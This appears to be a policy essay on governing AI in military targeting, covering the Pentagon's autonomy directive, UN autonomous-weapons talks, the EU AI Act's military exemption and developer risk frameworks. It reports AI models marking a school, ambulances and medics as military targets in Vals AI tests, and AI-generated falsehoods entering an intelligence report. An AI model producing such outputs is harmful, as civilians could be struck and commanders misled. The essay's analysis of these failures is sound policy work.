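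The House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

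Extending the directive would constrain decisions to field or update targeting software. Testers would have to find out what the software does with a ten-year-old record, which in Maven's case might have revealed the missing check before the war. The extension would also delay updates. A team that improves its software every week cannot wait for senior officials each time, so the rule would need to distinguish minor changes, such as a new button, from changes to how the software ranks targets.

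### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" and that the conference settled on a weaker verb.

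Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The United States had proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a comparison of press accounts in the newsletter Banner and Backbone, notes that the sources disagree about France and Germany. The Guardian lists them among countries that preferred a non-binding text, and NPR among those that wanted a timetable for binding rules.

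Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair because the parties have agreed to write a text but can still make it voluntary.

In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee had supported a resolution that called for negotiations. Supporters could negotiate a treaty through the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, or outside the UN, as governments did with landmines in 1997. The main producers of autonomous weapons would probably not join. The landmine treaty still changed the behaviour of some countries that never joined it, but militaries may value autonomous weapons more than they valued mines.

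An agreement in 2028 might still not cover the deadliest known uses of AI, because the talks concern only autonomous weapons and people approved the strikes in Gaza and at Minab. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. A treaty could also encourage armies to add a quick human approval step to an autonomous weapon and call the system decision support.

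Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can reply that a ban should come before a weapon is common. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where, which makes it hard to judge proportionality. That is a good reason for a treaty, but decision-support systems would still have to be addressed in another forum.

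General Assembly resolution 80/58 started a wider discussion of military AI, with informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. These can cover targeting software, but they create no obligations. States have also signed several voluntary declarations on responsible military AI. Human Rights Watch finds the declarations' language too abstract and warns that vague talk of "responsibility" can obscure states' existing legal duties.

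### The EU's military exclusion

The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

The EU's AI Act excludes military AI partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. According to its preamble, international law is also the more suitable framework for military AI. Humanitarian law sets duties for every attack, but it has no equivalent of the act's technical files, registration or market regulators, so it lacks the comparable detail that this reasoning assumes.

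The word "exclusively" keeps some products partly within the act. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to police forces and to an army, it must meet the act's requirements for the police version, but the army's use is exempt. The act's separate duties for general-purpose models apply to a company that sells a chatbot in Europe, even if it also sells to armed forces. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice, developers of the most capable models assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They must also consider other serious risks, but the code does not name conventional warfare.

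A European army could therefore use targeting software that no regulator outside its own government had examined. Removing the exclusion might not help, because few civilian regulators have staff who can judge a targeting process or the security clearance to see one. A more realistic reform would leave the act unchanged and have each parliament require similar records from its own defence ministry.

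### Developers' risk frameworks and conventional warfare

AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the precautions they will take if a model has them. The main American developers' 2025 versions had similar lists. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's list also included manipulation and models that undermine human control. None of these versions had a category for conventional warfare, though developers revise the documents often.

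The reason for the omission is that the frameworks cover abilities that would let a small group cause a catastrophe it could not cause before, and an air force already has missiles. But a model can mark a school as a military target, as Claude Opus 5.5 usually did in Vals AI's tests, without crossing a threshold for such abilities. Anthropic has since measured how well its models perform on tactical intelligence and conventional weapons tasks. That is a start, but a framework also commits the company to act when a score is high.

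In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that developers have taken terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and stripped them of their meaning. In established practice, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then test a system for a stated use against that limit. Khlaaf and West's model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. He proposed that a nuclear plant's risk should not exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life.

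Nobody has set such limits for AI. Khlaaf and West contend that companies have set their own instead, and justify them by an arms race with China and speculative existential risks. They regard this as undemocratic, based on Starr's view that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and leave decisions about them to others. They also think this practice will put unreliable systems into military use.

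In defence testing, an army that wants a model to tell ambulances from military trucks in drone video could require fewer than one error in 1,000, at dusk and in smoke. The model's developer might instead test whether it can help a novice make a virus. Finding that it cannot would not show how accurately it identifies ambulances.

Developers can reply that they never meant their evaluations to replace the army's. A general-purpose model has no single stated use, so someone has to test it for dangerous abilities before any customer has decided how to use it. The developer also cannot test a classified use it doesn't know about. On this view, the buyer should do the testing that Khlaaf and West want, and Congress has taken a step towards that. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, the defence act for 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon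 uses.

This reply explains well who should test what, but it fails if the buyer skips its own tests because the supplier has a reputation for safety. Purpose testing also has a limitation, which Khlaaf and West partly acknowledge when they write that safety-critical risks concern failures that arise in the attempt to achieve a system's intent, "and not the intent itself". They want military systems to comply with humanitarian law, which would rule out some purposes. But a planning tool could meet every limit they describe and still support an unlawful raid like the one on Caracas.

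Khlaaf and West also reject human performance as the standard, because AI fails in unpredictable ways that differ from human errors. This is hard to accept in full. Human analysts make serious mistakes too, as when they misread water containers as explosives in Kabul, and an army that must choose between analysts and software needs to know which makes fewer. But Khlaaf and West are right that an average can mislead, since one faulty program can repeat the same mistake across 1,000 targets on the same day.

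### Human approval as a safeguard

Armed forces usually answer worries about targeting software by promising that a person will decide. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast). David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that this is "the standard that matters". He distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it.

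The standard of "appropriate" human judgment is deliberately flexible. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic defence in an empty stretch of sea may use enough judgment at that moment, and a rule requiring approval to fire at each incoming missile could get the crew killed. But the standard includes no measure of what is appropriate, so militaries can claim that almost any arrangement meets it.

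In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that foresees a change from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon replied that a human is always "in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This reply describes current practice, so it may be accurate even if the doctrine is right about the future. The new doctrine also says more than the old one about reducing civilian harm.

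In September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) examined what the technology means for human rights. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer's approval of a strike does not show that he had the time and information to refuse it.

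Approval records alone do not show how carefully officers check a program's recommendations. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. An officer who checks nothing approves all 1,000, while one who finds 40 of the errors approves 960. An inspector who sees an approval rate of 96% cannot tell whether the officer was careful without knowing how many recommendations were wrong.

Airports get around this problem with software that adds pictures of fake weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. A headquarters could similarly put known civilian sites among the recommended targets and count how many its officers reject. If they reject 16 of 20, the review catches about 80% of errors of that kind. The headquarters would need a reliable lock to prevent anyone from attacking the planted sites. A commander might reasonably refuse to run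 such a test during a battle, but it would be much easier to run in the weeks when staff build target lists.

### Proposals on speed, evidence and moratoriums

Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, until states have rules on data, human control and transparency. A moratorium would restrict whether armies use the software at all, and would have stopped the 20-second checks in Gaza. It would also stop uses that might spare civilians, such as a program that warns of people near a target, if planners relied on it. The phrase "the basis for" also leaves a loophole, because an army can always say the officer's judgment was the basis and the software only informed it.

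Which precautions are feasible depends partly on how much time attackers have, but Human Rights Watch argues that an army "should not be able to manufacture the very time pressure" that it then uses as an excuse. By this argument, Maven's speed would not be a defence for the missed checks at Minab.

The opposing argument is that surprise is a real military advantage, which the law allows commanders to consider. An attack that lasts weeks may also kill more people than a fast one. The two positions are closer if the duty to check varies with the target. An attacker may have only minutes to check a missile launcher, but one who plans to bomb a building that has been on file for years should have to explain a failure to check a recent picture of it.

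Lawmakers or commanders could turn this duty into a rule on pace. If each fixed target needs 30 minutes of human review, and a headquarters has 20 qualified reviewers who work ten hours a day, the most it can approve is

20 reviewers × 10 hours × 2 targets per hour = 400 targets a day

A military would need 50 reviewers to attack 1,000 fixed targets in a day, or it would have to start the reviews earlier. Faster software alone would no longer increase the number of strikes. An officer could still leave a file open for half an hour without reading it, so the rule would work better combined with planted errors.

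Blanchard and Bruun's study for SIPRI examines a commander's decision about how to configure a system. The same equipment can be decision support in one mode and an autonomous weapon in another, so rules that apply to only one of these categories are easy to avoid. Their comparison supports rules about how people and machines interact, which would cover both. Such rules could require a senior officer's consent to switch from manual to automatic approval, however the system is classified.

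A narrower proposal in Just Security is that targeting models should be able to recognise protected emblems such as the red cross. This would limit which sites a program nominates, and it might have kept models from marking the ambulances and medics in Vals AI's drone images. It would not have helped the school at Minab, which displayed no such emblem as far as anyone has reported.

### Checking compliance under secrecy

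An army cannot publish its target lists, so outsiders will never directly check compliance with most of these rules. Inspectors with security clearances could check it if the software kept the necessary records.

| Rule | Decision it constrains | What a cleared inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Extend Directive 3000.09 to target selection | Fielding or updating targeting software | Test results for the version in use |
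| Approve a range of settings in the weapons review | Changing a score threshold | The log of settings, with the name of whoever changed them |
| Moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting | Using the software's output to choose a target | Whether each file holds enough evidence from other sources |
| Recent evidence and a minimum review time | The pace of attack | The date of the latest image and the time spent on each file |
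| Planted errors | Relying on human approval | The share that officers rejected |
| Recognition of protected emblems | Which sites the software nominates | Scores on test images, some of which could be public |

The inspector could publish totals without revealing a target. If the inspector reported, for example, that 12% of the fixed sites struck had no image from the past year, a legislature would learn a great deal and an enemy would learn little of use. Record-keeping has to be in place before the war, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards how long an analyst looked at a screen. Commanders will also object that a log of their hesitations could become evidence against them. Aviation regulators responded to a similar fear among pilots by protecting honest reports of mistakes from punishment, but a state cannot promise such protection for a suspected war crime.

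None of these rules sets the number of civilian deaths a commander may accept or addresses whether the war is lawful. But an inspector could record the limit in force for each strike and report changes to a legislative committee. In the United States, elected politicians could then consider the limits when deciding whether to refuse money for a campaign. The committee would see the limits only if the executive cooperated, and its members might approve of a high one.

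Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspections of this kind. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they want inspectors general to have unrestricted access to two cases: the use of outdated data in the Minab strike, and a military interception that commanders reportedly called off after AI-generated falsehoods entered an intelligence report. Their letter relies on press reports and does not establish either failure. The senators were in the minority when they wrote it, but Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and Greenberg Traurig lists Reed as next in line to chair the Armed Services Committee, which can call witnesses and demand documents.
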